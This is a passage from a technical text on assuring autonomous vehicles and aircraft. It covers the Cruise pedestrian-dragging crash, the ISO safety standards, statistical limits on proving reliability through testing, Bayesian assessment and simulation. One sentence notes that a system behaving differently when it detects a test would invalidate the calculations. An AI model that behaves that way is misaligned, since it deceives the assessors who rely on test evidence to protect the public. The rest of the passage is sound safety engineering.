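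Engineers can handle a large number of cases by grouping similar ones and sampling from them. The Level A coverage criterion also avoids testing every combination, but only because a programmer has already written down the decision with all its conditions. Nobody can be sure that a list of the conditions an aircraft may meet in the open sky is complete. If the developer forgets that someone on the ground may shine a laser at the aircraft's camera, none of the 9.8 million combinations will include a laser.

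According to Fisher and colleagues, current certification often assumes that the possible hazards are finite, that engineers can identify them beforehand, and that they will stay the same for the life of the system. Leahy, Asgari and colleagues (2024) write in *Grand Challenges in the Verification of Autonomous Systems* that engineers often verify a system against a model of its surroundings. Because engineers cannot model what they do not know about, they have to rely on their expectations of what could happen.

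### Harm with no part broken

Carmakers use two standards for the dangers of a vehicle's electronics. ISO 26262, first published in 2011 and revised in 2018, covers hazards caused by malfunctions, such as a broken sensor or a programming mistake. Engineers grade each hazard by how badly it could hurt someone, how often the car is in a situation where it could do so, and how easily the driver or others could avert the harm. Together, the grades set an integrity level from A to D, with D the strictest. A potentially fatal malfunction in an everyday situation gets Level B if almost any driver could control it and Level D if many could not. Removing the driver can therefore raise the level, much as removing the pilot does for the freight aircraft.

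ISO 21448 (2022), *Safety of the intended functionality*, covers hazards that remain when a car works as its designers intended, without a malfunction, as well as foreseeable misuse. It attributes such hazards to an insufficient specification or to insufficient performance. For instance, the specification may give no instruction for a police officer waving traffic through a red light, or the camera may be unable to pick out the officer against a low sun. The developer looks for circumstances that expose such weaknesses, tries to reduce the number of undiscovered dangerous situations, and then has to argue that the remaining risk is acceptable.

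When a car brakes hard on a motorway for no good reason, the standard that covers the hazard depends on the cause. If a cracked cable sent a false signal, the hazard falls under ISO 26262. If the radar worked properly but the software mistook the echo from a metal bridge for a stopped lorry, it falls under ISO 21448. Replacing parts would not help in the second case, because every car of that model would do the same under the same bridge.

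### The Cruise collision

On the evening of 2 October 2023, a driverless taxi operated by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, was waiting at a red light in San Francisco beside a Nissan with a human driver. Both cars set off when the light turned green. A pedestrian who was crossing against her signal passed in front of the Cruise car and stopped in the Nissan's lane, where oncoming traffic blocked her way. The Nissan hit her and threw her in front of the Cruise car.

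Cruise hired the engineering firm Exponent to find the technical causes of the crash, and released Exponent's report with parts blacked out (Cruise, 2024). *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) re-examines that material and puts its scattered timings in order. Times in the table are measured from the moment the Cruise car struck the pedestrian.

| Seconds | Event |
|---|---|
| −7.9 | The pedestrian enters the crossing. The Cruise car is accelerating at about 9 km/h. |
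| −5.3 | She leaves the Cruise car's lane. The car has reached about 22 km/h. |
| −4.8 | The software's predicted paths for her and the Nissan are consistent with a collision. |
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits her at 35 km/h without braking. |
| −0.78 | She lands in the Cruise car's lane. Braking any later than this cannot avoid contact. |
| −0.25 | The Cruise car's software commands braking and steering. |
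| 0 | The car hits her at 30 km/h, and a front wheel then runs over her. |
| 1.78 | The car stops. |
| 1.83 | The car moves off again to pull over, with her underneath. |
| Within 5 | Remote staff connect to the car. |
| 5.8 | A mismatch in wheel rotation triggers another stop. |
| 8.8 | The car comes to rest about 6 metres further on. |

She survived with severe injuries. Exponent found no hardware failure or software fault that could have contributed, so the collision falls largely outside ISO 26262. It involved both of the weaknesses that ISO 21448 covers.

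The perception error began after the Nissan hit her, when the software tracked her only intermittently. At impact, the car's lidar sensors, which measure distance with laser light, detected little of her except a raised leg bent towards the next lane. The software worked out where an impact had occurred from the positions of the objects it had just been tracking. Her last recorded position was wrong, so the software registered a collision at the side of the car instead of the front. A mistake in the map made things worse. The car had stopped in the outermost lane, where the manoeuvre was meant to take it, but somebody had mislabelled the edge of that lane, so the software did not accept the spot as a stopping place.

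The specified behaviour had a gap in how the car responded to this information. Cruise's designers had prescribed an emergency stop after a frontal collision like this one, but after a side collision the car was to pull over. The software treated anything it hit that was not a motor vehicle as a possible person. It was therefore following its design when it registered a side impact with a possible pedestrian and set off again a twentieth of a second after stopping. The design did not require the car to establish where the person was or to wait for the remote staff, even though a true side impact can also leave someone under a wheel.

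Exponent names the car's mistaken detection of a side impact as the root cause of the second movement and the map as a contributing factor. It does not list the rule as a cause, though reviewing Cruise's wider safety systems was outside its task. Koopman gives the rule more weight, arguing that nothing should move until the position of every vulnerable person is unambiguous, including anyone who might be under the car. His diagnosis is better for anyone writing a specification, because sensors and maps will be wrong again. Correct tracking would have prevented the dragging, and a correct map probably would have too, but a rule against moving would have protected the pedestrian even with both errors.

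The pull-over was itself a safety feature, meant to reach a "minimal risk condition", the driving industry's term for the stable stop expected of a Level 4 car. Koopman points out that the SAE definition does not promise minimal risk. Whether the roadside is safer than the middle of the lane depends on whether anyone or anything is under the car.

A similar gap appeared before the impact, when perception was still good. The software tracked both the Nissan and the pedestrian accurately, and its predicted paths for them crossed. But the software used those predictions only to check for conflicts with the car's own path, so a likely collision a few feet away did not make the car slow down. Cruise staff later described the sequence in terms such as "unrealistic" and "insane hypothetical", which may be fair for a woman being thrown from one car into the path of another. But a requirement to slow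 down when a person in the next lane is about to be hit can be written without foreseeing where she will land.

Koopman also criticises the car for more than doubling its speed while she was crossing its lane. The car accelerated because it predicted that she would be out of the way in time. California's vehicle code requires a driver approaching someone in a crosswalk to exercise "all due care" and to slow down or take any other action necessary for the person's safety. Koopman considers the acceleration inconsistent with that law. Cruise could reply that no action was necessary while she was on course to clear the lane. The disagreement is over what careful driving means, and the developer had to settle it in advance by choosing a number for acceleration.

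Exponent doubts that anyone could have avoided the first impact. A human driver surprised at night typically needs 2 to 3 seconds to react and at least another 1.1 seconds to stop from that speed, for a total of at least 3.1 seconds, and only 2.9 were available. Software reacts faster. By Exponent's own stopping calculation, a car whose software commanded braking when the Nissan struck her would have had about 2 seconds to spare, which is hard to reconcile with Exponent's conclusion that the collision might have been unavoidable even then. Exponent is more critical of the dragging, and says that an alert human driver would have known that the car had hit something and would have investigated before driving on.

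Koopman warns that both the report and the legal inquiry published with it probably show Cruise in the best available light. His shorter account, *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (2024), mentions two precautions that did not require better sensors: waiting for remote confirmation before moving after a crash with a pedestrian, and keeping a safety driver in the car while the technology was still developing. Cruise recalled its system in November 2023. The recall record reproduced in *Cruise Llc* (2023) covers 950 vehicles and describes the defect as a collision detection subsystem that could wrongly make the car pull over after a crash.

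### Changes after approval

Cruise recalled its software in April 2023. According to *Ads software error may cause crash* (2023), a copy of the official notice, two versions could mispredict the movement of articulated vehicles such as buses and tractor-trailers. The version names contain dates four weeks apart, 12 January and 9 February. An agency that had examined the car in December 2022 would have had no direct evidence about either version, even though the car would have looked the same.

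Evidence can also go out of date even if the code doesn't change. Sensors drift, and streets and air routes change. If a company starts delivering parcels by drone beneath the freight aircraft's usual route, the developer's figures for how often the aircraft meets other traffic, and what kind, will be out of date. Topcu and colleagues conclude that assurance for autonomous systems cannot be settled permanently, because each argument holds only for the surroundings and threats assumed in it.

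Fisher, Collins and colleagues, in *Verifiable Self-Certifying Autonomous Systems*, propose that the machine keep checking whether it is still within the limits of its certificate. It would carry descriptions of its own parts and of those limits, and compare them with what is happening. If a sensor that should report 20 times a second slows to 10, the comparison reveals a fault. They acknowledge that a sensor sending wrong readings at the correct rate is harder to catch. The machine can also check only the limits that somebody wrote into the description. It would not detect a problem with the drones under the freight route unless the developer had recorded how much low-level traffic the certificate assumed.

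### People and machines that respond

In the summer of 2023, protesters in San Francisco found that they could immobilise a driverless taxi by putting a traffic cone on its bonnet. Stopping for an unexplained object in front of the sensors is sensible, but it became a weakness once people learnt that the car would do it every time. Traffic recordings from the previous year could not have contained the trick, because people invented it in response to the cars.

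The same problem arises when nobody is hostile. Suppose the developer of the freight aircraft replays recordings of real flights and checks that the software avoids each recorded aircraft. The pilots in those recordings never saw the freight aircraft. In a real encounter, the other pilot may turn as well, and if both aircraft turn the same way, they remain in conflict. Collision-avoidance equipment on airliners exchanges messages so that one aircraft climbs while the other descends. A glider without the equipment cannot do this, so the software has to allow for a glider pilot who may be reacting to what the freight aircraft has just done.

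Specifying and checking an autonomous system also involves the people who supervise it. Topcu and colleagues count coordination with a human operator as an additional source of dangerous failures. Cruise's remote staff connected quickly, within five seconds of the impact, but the car was already dragging the pedestrian. A test of connection speed alone would have missed this problem.

Developers also change their designs in response to public reaction. Residents and officials complained after Cruise's cars repeatedly stalled in the street and blocked traffic. Koopman suggests that this pressure may have encouraged the company to make its cars clear the lane quickly after a collision, though he offers no evidence that it did. If he is right, a change made in response to complaints about blocked traffic increased the danger to anyone lying under a car.

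### The challenges on the IEEE list

Leahy and colleagues write for a working group of the robotics society within the IEEE, the international engineering association. They attribute the difficulty to uncertainty about the surroundings and to context, meaning that the right decision may depend on law, ethics and social expectations as well as physical facts. They derive five areas for research from these two causes.

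The most basic difficulty is requirements. Developers need to turn expectations such as reasonable behaviour, or a limit on accidents per million hours, into checkable statements about particular functions. The group lists semantics next, meaning the different terms engineers use to describe the parts of a system. "If you see a pedestrian, stop at least ten feet away" involves seeing, deciding and braking, and a team may verify each separately without showing that the car will stop. In Cruise's car, for example, the decision rule produced the response its designers intended for a side collision, but it relied on a location that perception had got wrong.

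The third area is the operating envelope, the range of conditions in which the system can work. The group wants methods for distinguishing a machine that has left its envelope from one that has wrong information about the envelope. It also asks for new ways to verify planners and diagnostic software, including some equivalent of structural coverage for the models that such software relies on. The last area is the audience for the results. Regulators, insurers, users and bystanders need different explanations of the same evidence, and the group expects other autonomous machines to need explanations too.

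The list is a consensus among specialists from industry, universities and government. It puts the work in a rough order but sets no dates. Its agreement with the other proposals in this section is less independent than it looks, because Michael Fisher helped to write the list, the three-layer framework and the self-certification paper.

### What autonomy adds to complexity

Some of these difficulties come from complex software working in a changeable world, and would remain if a competent person took back the controls. An aircraft could still meet more combinations of conditions than anyone could test, and the FAA had given up on exhaustive testing of complex systems long before it had to consider autonomous ones. Software updates would still change the machine after approval. ISO 21448 applies to driver assistance as well as driverless cars, since a radar can mistake a bridge for a lorry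 whether or not a person is driving. The loss of traceability in components that learned their behaviour from data is a separate problem, caused by the learning. Leahy and colleagues treat artificial intelligence as largely separate from autonomy for much the same reason. A simple machine can make its own decisions in an unpredictable place, while an intelligent robot in a strictly controlled factory may be merely automated.

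Autonomy creates the need to write down professional judgement, and the need for the machine to recognise when a situation has gone beyond its instructions and do something sensible anyway. The way other people respond to the machine is only partly a problem of autonomy, since human drivers also adapt to each other, but a human driver notices a prank with a traffic cone and gets out to remove it.

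Autonomy also makes the general problems more dangerous. With a safety driver on board, the Cruise car would still have had the same tracking software, faulty map and rule about side impacts, but Koopman thinks the driver could have prevented the dragging and might have braked before the first impact. That is a judgement about one accident, and people are poor monitors of machines that seldom fail. But it explains how a specification can have gaps for years without anyone being hurt, as long as someone in the vehicle steps in when it fails to cover a situation.

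A developer can reduce both burdens by narrowing the operational design domain. In a corridor closed to other traffic, the freight aircraft would meet far fewer combinations, and its software would seldom need anything like airmanship. But the developer would then have to show that the corridor stays closed, and the aircraft could no longer use the shared airspace that made the avoidance function necessary.

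## Testing, simulation and the statistics of rare failures

A developer who cannot list every situation could fly the freight aircraft on its normal routes while the agency counts the failures. This turns up situations that nobody wrote down. But one failure in a billion hours is so rare that the developer would probably see none, and would have to argue from their absence that the aircraft is reliable enough.

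### The zero-failure rule

Suppose that the avoidance function fails with probability p in any hour of flight, and that one hour has no effect on the next. The probability of flying n hours without a failure is then (1 − p)ⁿ. To rule out a failure rate of p or worse, the developer flies until a clean record would be unlikely at that rate. If "unlikely" means a 5 per cent chance, the developer needs

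(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p). When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, and ln 0.05 is about −3, so

n ≈ 3/p

Supporting a claim of fewer than one failure in 1,000 hours therefore takes 3,000 hours of flight without a failure. For fewer than one in a billion hours, it takes 3 billion, or about 342,000 years of continuous flight. The fleet of 500 freight aircraft in the earlier example flies 20 million hours in its whole life, so the developer would need 150 times that many hours without a failure before the agency approved the first aircraft.

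Accepting less confidence does not help much. At 50 per cent confidence, the multiplier falls from 3 to 0.7, which still means 79,000 years of testing. At the usual 95 per cent, a single failure during the test raises the multiplier to 4.7.

That 95 per cent means that a function with a true failure rate above one in a billion would pass the test at most one time in twenty. It is not the probability that this function's rate is below one in a billion, which also depends on what the agency had reason to believe before the test.

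### Road deaths

*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND Corporation report by Kalra and Paddock, applied the same rule to driverless cars. The American road death rate in 2013 was 1.09 per 100 million miles driven. To show with 95 per cent confidence that driverless cars do no worse, a developer would need 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles an hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance.

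Testing takes the fewest miles if the cars drive perfectly. If they killed people at the same rate as human drivers, an agency would have to wait for about 96 deaths to estimate that rate to within 20 per cent. That would take 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same hundred cars. Less serious events are easier to measure because they are more common. Human drivers had 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, so about 4 million miles without an injury would support a claim that the cars match that rate.

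Fleets have grown since 2016, and 2,500 cars running continuously could cover 275 million miles in six months. But a company that runs 2,500 cars on public roads has already released them, so other road users bear the risk that testing should have ruled out first.

The argument was more than twenty years old when RAND published it. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a December 2025 post to a system safety mailing list, Ladkin (2025) regretted that Kalra and Paddock had cited neither of the argument's predecessors in aerospace. In the same exchange, Koopman called the RAND paper dated because researchers have since explored the limits of such calculations.

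### Two papers from 1993

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli of NASA looked for ways to avoid the long test and found none. Their target was one failure in a billion ten-hour flights, which is ten times stricter per hour than the FAA's limit. A system that just met this target would run for 1.14 million years on average before it failed. Testing 10,000 copies side by side would shorten the average wait for a failure to 114 years, but makers of expensive flight equipment can rarely afford to test more than ten.

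Engineers can also try to learn from debugging, in which they run a program until it fails, fix the fault and run it again. A reliability growth model fits a curve to the results and predicts the failure rate after the latest fix. Butler and Finelli fitted such a curve to data from an earlier experiment, in which one program's failure probability per input fell from 0.98 after the first fix to 0.0008 after the sixth. On the curve, each further fix cut this probability to about a quarter of its previous value.

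To meet the target, a flight-control program that handles ten inputs a second must fail on no more than about three inputs in a million billion. The curve reaches that level after 23 fixes. The 23rd bug would cause a failure only once in about 340,000 years, so the engineers would have to wait that long to find it. (The resemblance to the earlier 342,000 years is a coincidence.) For the other five programs in the experiment, the waits were between 45,000 and 680,000 years. These figures assume that a curve fitted to six points holds for the next seventeen.

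Developers of driverless cars keep a similar record of disengagements, the occasions when a human driver takes over. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, consider growth models useful for planning tests with such data, but warn against extrapolating the trend to support a safety claim. Disengagements can also become rarer because drivers have come to trust the car.

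Redundancy looks more promising. Suppose three teams write the avoidance program separately and the aircraft follows the majority. Each version handles one input a second and fails on one in a million, or about once every 12 days. If the failures are independent, two versions fail together on about three inputs in a trillion, and the aircraft goes wrong about once in 93 million hours.

The multiplication gives the wrong answer if the teams make mistakes in the same places. Suppose that one input in 100 is difficult, such as a glider against broken cloud, and that each version gets a tenth of the difficult inputs wrong and none of the easy ones. Each version then fails on one input in 1,000. If the failures were independent, two given versions would fail together on one input in a million, but they do so on one in 10,000.

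John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested the assumption that separately written versions of a program fail independently. They ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs. The versions failed on an average of 7 inputs in 10,000, and they failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Some researchers disputed the experiment, but others obtained the same result.

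That experiment worked because the programs were fairly unreliable. With very reliable programs, joint failures would be too rare to observe. Suppose that each of three versions fails once in 100,000 hours. Independence predicts a joint failure about once in 3 billion hours. If the true figure were once in 10 million, a century of testing would most likely show no joint failure, and an engineer who took this as proof of independence would overstate the system's reliability more than three-hundredfold. Building a critical function in two or three different ways probably does make aircraft safer. Butler and Finelli show only that nobody can calculate the gain by multiplying the failure rates.

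Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar conclusion from probability theory in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993). Imagine an observer who starts with no opinion and treats every failure rate as equally likely. After t hours without a failure, the observer should put the chance of surviving another s hours at

t / (t + s)

After a thousand hours without a failure, a system has even odds of running failure-free for the next thousand, but only about a 1 in 1,000 chance of doing so for the next million. To be confident that it will run for a billion hours without failing, an observer must either watch it for roughly a billion hours or believe from the start that it is extremely reliable. Littlewood and Strigini doubted that good development practice, experience with similar products or mathematical proof could justify such a belief at these levels of reliability.

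### Targets that testing can reach

Testing works much better for modest targets. *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* (Ashmore, 2014) cites a calculation that 4.61 million tests without a failure support a claim of one failure in a million demands, at 99 per cent confidence. An automated rig can run that many tests if the software acts only on demand and responds quickly.

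Sometimes engineers can test every possible input. Ashmore, who worked at the British defence ministry's research laboratory, had a rig that ran 320 test cases a second on each processor core. A program that takes three 8-bit numbers and three on-off flags has 134 million possible inputs. At that speed, 32 cores would run them all in under four hours.

Software that decides whether to open a parachute after an engine failure might be simple enough to test this way. The avoidance function is not, because it runs continuously and its output depends on earlier inputs. By the same arithmetic, continuous software would need 4.61 million hours of testing rather than 4.61 million tests, which Ashmore thinks is barely plausible.

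He wants even a rough estimate of the probability that the software will fail, because leaving it out can lead engineers to work on the wrong part of the design. Suppose an accident happens if a valve fails, which has a probability of 1 in 100,000, or if a program and its mechanical backup both fail. The backup fails 1 time in 100. Engineers who treat the program as practically perfect will work on the valve. But if the program also fails 1 time in 100, independently of the backup, the probability that both fail is 1 in 10,000, ten times that of the valve failing.

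### Starting from a belief

An agency usually knows something about a system before testing it, and Bayesian statistics lets it use that knowledge. The assessor starts with a prior distribution, which assigns a probability to each possible failure rate, and updates it as results come in. But when a test produces few or no failures, the conclusion depends heavily on the shape of the prior, which nobody can fully justify.

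Conservative Bayesian inference requires much less from the assessor than a full prior distribution. In an example from Zhao and colleagues, the assessor is 90 per cent confident that a driverless car causes deaths at no more than a hundredth of the human rate, and specifies nothing else about its safety. Infinitely many priors fit this belief. The method uses the one that leaves the assessor least confident after the test.

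If the test produces no deaths, that worst prior puts all its probability on two rates. It puts 90 per cent on the goal itself, a hundredth of the human rate, because a clean record is less likely at that rate than at any other that meets the goal, and so supports it least. The other 10 per cent covers cars that miss the goal. It weakens the claim most when placed just above the human rate, where a car is not safe enough to support the claim but still has a good chance of passing. Placing it on a much higher rate would help the developer, because a car that dangerous would soon kill someone, so a clean record would rule it out.

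Write θ for the prior confidence, ε for the goal and p for the rate the developer wants to claim. Bayes' theorem then gives the confidence after n clean miles:

θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − p)ⁿ]

Setting this to 95 per cent and solving for n gives

n ≈ ln[19(1 − θ)/θ] / (p − ε)

Zhao and colleagues report the results for prior confidence of 10 and 90 per cent. The other rows below follow from the same formula.

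| Prior confidence that the car is 100 times safer than a human driver | Miles without a death needed to claim that it is as safe as one |
|---|---|
| 10% | 476 million |
| 50% | 273 million |
| 80% | 144 million |
| 90% | 69 million |
| 95% | 0 |

For someone who starts out 50 per cent confident that a car is 100 times safer than a human driver, the requirement is almost the same as RAND's. For someone who starts out 90 per cent confident, it falls by three-quarters, to 69 million miles. But that person must already be at least 90 per cent confident that the car is as safe as a human driver, so the test miles add only the last five percentage points.

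The method is also strict after a death. Suppose that the developer wants to claim a rate of 4.12 deaths per billion miles and one death occurs. A Bayesian who started with every rate equally likely would require 1.15 billion miles in total, while the conservative method requires 3.88 billion, even with the 90 per cent prior. No amount of driving without a death can support a claim of a rate lower than the goal, because the assessor never stated how likely any lower rate was.

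If a farm vehicle must fail less than once in 1,000 miles and the goal is once in 10,000, the same prior cuts the test from about 3,000 failure-free miles to about 830. For the freight aircraft, with a goal 100 times stricter than one in a billion, the prior cuts the test from 342,000 years to 86,000.

### Where 90 per cent could come from

Zhao and colleagues suggest asking what fraction of similar, similarly verified systems proved free of dangerous faults after long use. For cars, they mainly have in mind a simple backup that brings the vehicle to a safe stop and contains no learned components, so that conventional methods can verify it. Simulation without failures could strengthen the belief that a system has no such faults.

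Comparable systems are scarce. If ten earlier systems all turned out to be sound, then under the zero-failure rule up to 26 per cent of such systems could still be unsound. Getting that figure below 10 per cent takes 29 sound systems, all similar enough to the new one for the comparison to be valid. Road use could not have confirmed that these systems met so strict a goal, because each would have needed about 27.5 billion miles and no driverless fleet has driven nearly that far.

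The backup is a better source, because engineers can examine it directly. But verification shows only that it meets its specification, and Cruise's pull-over after a collision was a safety feature that roughly met its own. Evidence about the development process is limited because, as Graydon and Holloway had already pointed out, little is known about how well such processes predict safety. An assessor must also avoid using the same simulations both to justify the prior and as test results.

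A developer could choose a goal that is easier to defend, such as being twice as safe as a human driver. With 90 per cent confidence that the system meets that goal, the required distance rises from 69 million miles to 137 million. Strigini helped to write the pessimistic paper of 1993 and also helped to develop this method. The two are consistent, because both show that an agency can accept a short test of a very demanding claim only if it already believes most of the claim.

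### Doubting the test

All these calculations assume that the outcome of each mile or demand is independent of the others. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, allow the assessor to doubt this assumption. In one of their examples, the assessor is 75 per cent confident that a protection system fails on no more than 1 demand in 100,000, and wants to establish that it fails on no more than 1 in 10,000. If the assessor also suspects that successes may come in long runs, confidence in the 1 in 10,000 bound rises with the first tests without a failure, then starts to fall as more such tests follow.

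A system that fails once in 100,000 demands should fail at least once in several million. If it doesn't, the assessor has to consider that the tests may be too easy or that the program checking the answers may miss failures. In some cases, a few failures leave the assessor more confident than none would, because they show that the tests can reveal failures.

The fall does not happen if the system may be perfect, as a very simple one might be, but confidence is still limited. Under the formula, an assessor who is 70 per cent confident of perfection and sees a 10 per cent chance that the test results depend completely on one another can never be more than about 87.5 per cent confident, however many tests succeed.

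The test inputs also have to occur in the same proportions as in real use. If gliders will make up a tenth of the freight aircraft's real encounters but only a hundredth of its test encounters, a test record without failures is weak evidence of the real failure rate. If a system behaved differently whenever it detected a test, the calculation would be invalid.

### After a software change

Suppose version A of a car's software has driven 69 million miles without a death, which is enough in the 90 per cent case, and the company then releases version B. The assessor believes B is probably no worse than A. Zhao and colleagues calculate how far B must drive before the assessor can make the same claim about B.

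| Confidence that B is no worse than A | Further miles without a death |
|---|---|
| 100% | 0 |
| 99% | About 19 million |
| 80% | About 170 million |

A 1 per cent doubt that B matches A adds 19 million miles to the distance B must cover. If the assessor is only 80 per cent confident of the match, B needs more than twice as many miles as A did, even though it can draw on A's record. This is because the assessor was 90 per cent confident that A met the engineering goal, but believes only that B probably matches A. In the worst case, A is good and B is bad.

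Further driving by A at first lowers the requirement for B, because it makes A, and therefore B, more likely to be safe. Beyond a certain point it raises the requirement again, because a very long clean record favours the possibility that A is exceptionally safe, in which case B could be worse than A and still have a good predecessor.

The same arithmetic applies when a company moves unchanged software to another city. If new versions came out every four weeks, as Cruise's recalled versions did, a developer would need very strong evidence that each change was harmless, or would have to drive an enormous distance every month. Zhao and colleagues suggest that a simple backup might keep a car's overall failure rate roughly constant while its learned software changes, but acknowledge that each change also alters the failures the backup has to catch.

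### What the log leaves out

*The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) examines another weakness in test records. Fidelity here means how much detail the log contains, not how closely the test resembles real traffic. The paper's example is a monitor that approves or blocks each manoeuvre a driverless car proposes. The monitor can fail by blocking a safe manoeuvre or approving a dangerous one, and many logs would record the failure but not which kind it was.

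If a monitor has never failed, distinguishing between kinds of mistake makes no difference to the assessment. But suppose it makes one mistake after about 900 billion correct decisions. An assessor who knows only that it failed would need roughly 10 billion further correct decisions to regain the lost confidence, while one who knows which mistake it made would need about 10 trillion. A good monitor might almost never make that particular mistake, so a single instance counts heavily against the monitor. If the assessor has no grounds for thinking that even good monitors occasionally make each kind of mistake, no number of further correct decisions would restore confidence.

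An assessor with a poor log can therefore be too optimistic even when using a method designed to be cautious. Salako and Muhammad propose repeating the calculation for every combination of mistakes that fits the log and keeping the lowest confidence. They use illustrative numbers and do not convert decisions into miles or accidents. But their result gives developers a good reason to record, from the first day of testing, what kind of failure occurred, since they may not be able to reconstruct it afterwards.

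### Testing by scenario

Most flight hours in a plain test are uneventful. Scenario testing skips them and puts the system into the encounters that matter, usually in simulation. Engineers define a type of encounter, such as a glider crossing from the left, and vary the speed, angle, height and visibility.

Suppose that the freight aircraft meets a glider that broadcasts nothing once in 1,000 flight hours. If the avoidance function fails in one such encounter in a million, the failure rate from gliders is

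1/1,000 × 1/1,000,000 = 1/1,000,000,000 per flight hour

By the zero-failure rule, 3 million simulated encounters without a failure would support the second figure. Simulating that many encounters is feasible, whereas flying 3 billion hours is not. The developer needs fewer trials because it measures how often encounters occur separately from how often the software fails in them.

The result is only as accurate as the estimate of how often encounters occur. If the aircraft really meets a glider once in 100 hours, the failure rate is ten times the limit, and more simulated encounters would not reveal the error. The developer would also have to calculate the same product for every other type of encounter and add them up, and the sum would leave out any type that nobody has thought of.

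If a developer tests software only on difficult scenarios, passing 50,000 of them is evidence about how it handles those cases, but it can't be converted into a failure rate unless the developer also knows how often they occur. Salako and Muhammad cite calls for firmer statistics on when such testing can stop, how much risk remains afterwards and how far to trust the simulation.

### Making rare failures common

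Showing that a failure rate is below a limit is easier than measuring the rate itself. With plain random runs, the relative error of an estimate is about one divided by the square root of the number of failures observed. Reducing the error to 10 per cent therefore takes about 100 failures. If one encounter in a million ends in failure, engineers need about 100 million runs. At ten seconds a run, one processor would take about 32 years.

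Importance sampling reduces the number of simulation runs needed by simulating dangerous conditions more often than they really occur, then correcting for the exaggeration. Suppose that nearly all failures happen when a glider approaches out of a low sun, which occurs in 1 encounter in 10,000, and that the software fails in 1 in 100 of those encounters. The engineers simulate only low-sun encounters, so 1 run in 100 fails. They weight each failure by the real frequency of that encounter divided by its frequency in the simulation. Here, every weight is 1/10,000.

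After 10,000 runs, the engineers can expect about 100 failures. Their estimate is

100 × 1/10,000 ÷ 10,000 = 1/1,000,000

The error is again about 10 per cent, but the simulation takes 28 hours instead of 32 years.

The saving depends on the weights being nearly equal. Suppose one of the failures is an encounter that the sampling made only 100 times as common as in reality, so its weight is 1/100. That one run adds as much to the estimate as the other hundred failures combined. The engineers will then report either one failure in a million or two in a million, depending on whether that run happened to turn up.

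The problem is worse if the sampling leaves out a whole class of failures. If as many real failures come from gliders climbing from below as from gliders in the sun, the true rate is two in a million. The engineers would still report one in a million with an error of 10 per cent, because the error covers only chance variation among the encounters they chose to simulate. Taking a tenth of the runs from ordinary conditions partly protects against this by ensuring that no weight exceeds 10, but 1,000 ordinary runs would be very unlikely to contain a failure that occurs once in a million.

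Engineers rarely know beforehand where the failures are. In the cross-entropy method, they run a first batch of encounters, keep those that came closest to a collision, make similar encounters more likely in the next batch, and repeat. Salako and Muhammad note that researchers have used such methods on complete driverless-car software. The search can settle on one kind of near-collision and miss others that looked harmless in the first batch.

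With splitting, the engineers don't have to choose the conditions. They define a series of stages, for example passing within 1,000 metres of the glider, then 500, then 200. Whenever a simulated flight reaches a stage, they copy it and continue each copy with different random events. If one flight in ten gets from each stage to the next, six stages lead to an event with a probability of one in a million, and each stage needs only a modest number of runs. This works well when danger builds up gradually, but not when the camera suddenly loses a glider it had been tracking normally.

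### When the simulator is wrong

By 2020, Waymo had driven more than 20 million miles on public roads and more than 10 billion in simulation, according to Zhao and colleagues. The simulated total was 36 times the 275 million miles in the RAND study, but it could not settle the question, because simulation cannot reveal fatal crashes in situations that the simulator does not reproduce.

Suppose thin haze hides a glider from the freight aircraft's camera in one encounter in 100,000, but the simulator has no haze. The engineers measure one failure in a million simulated encounters, while the real figure is eleven in a million. Extra runs only make them more certain of the wrong number. Importance sampling does not help, because it can make haze more common only if the simulator already includes it.

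Errors in the assumed frequencies also distort the estimated failure rate. If the low sun occurs in 1 encounter in 2,000 instead of the assumed 1 in 10,000, the weights, and therefore the estimated failure rate, are five times too small.

A simulator can also model the physics correctly but omit something important, as Boeing's did when it left the alarms out of its MCAS test. A simulation of the Cruise collision would have been of little use unless it reproduced what lidar detects when a person is lying under the front of a car.

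Engineers validate a simulator by comparing it with reality, usually one part at a time. They check its model of the aircraft's motion against flight tests, its sensor models against recorded data, and its model of other traffic against radar tracks. They can then fly some complete encounters in real aircraft, preferably after recording the simulator's predictions so that nobody can adjust the simulator to match the results. If they are unsure of a value, such as how quickly a glider pilot turns, they vary it to see whether the conclusion changes. European Union rules from 2022 on approving fully automated vehicles require manufacturers that rely on simulation to assess the credibility of their tools.

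The zero-failure rule limits what the complete comparisons can show. If the engineers fly 300 encounters and the simulator predicts every outcome correctly, they can claim with 95 per cent confidence that the simulator is wrong in fewer than 1 in 100 encounters of that kind. Lowering that rate to one in a million would take 3 million real encounters, all predicted correctly, and simulation was supposed to make so many real tests unnecessary.

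Engineers also have physical grounds for trusting a simulator. The laws of motion hold in encounters that nobody has flown, so a well-tested model of how the aircraft turns should extend to new manoeuvres. Engineers have no comparable laws for how a particular program responds to a hazy camera image, or for what a frightened pilot does. Some newer simulators generate camera and lidar data with neural networks trained on recorded drives. The generated data can look very realistic, but these simulators too are least reliable in conditions that are rare in the recordings.

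Even results from the road depend partly on simulation. When a safety driver takes over, nobody sees what the car would have done, so engineers reconstruct it from the recording, a practice Kalra and Paddock described in 2016. Salako and Muhammad describe the same difficulty for a monitor that brakes, since a safe outcome after braking does not show that braking was necessary. They add that such reconstructions depend on the model and may not be definitive. A record of a million miles with no serious failure can therefore include dozens of cases where a person intervened and a simulation predicted that nothing would have happened otherwise.

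## Mathematical proof: what it can establish about an autonomous system

A test shows how the freight aircraft behaved in one encounter, and engineers have to use statistics to infer how it would behave in encounters that nobody ran. Formal verification tries to cover all encounters at once by proving mathematically that a model of a system satisfies a precisely stated property. The engineer supplies the model, which describes how the system can change from moment to moment. The engineer also supplies the property, such as that the aircraft never descends below 150 metres, and the assumptions, such as the largest possible altimeter error.

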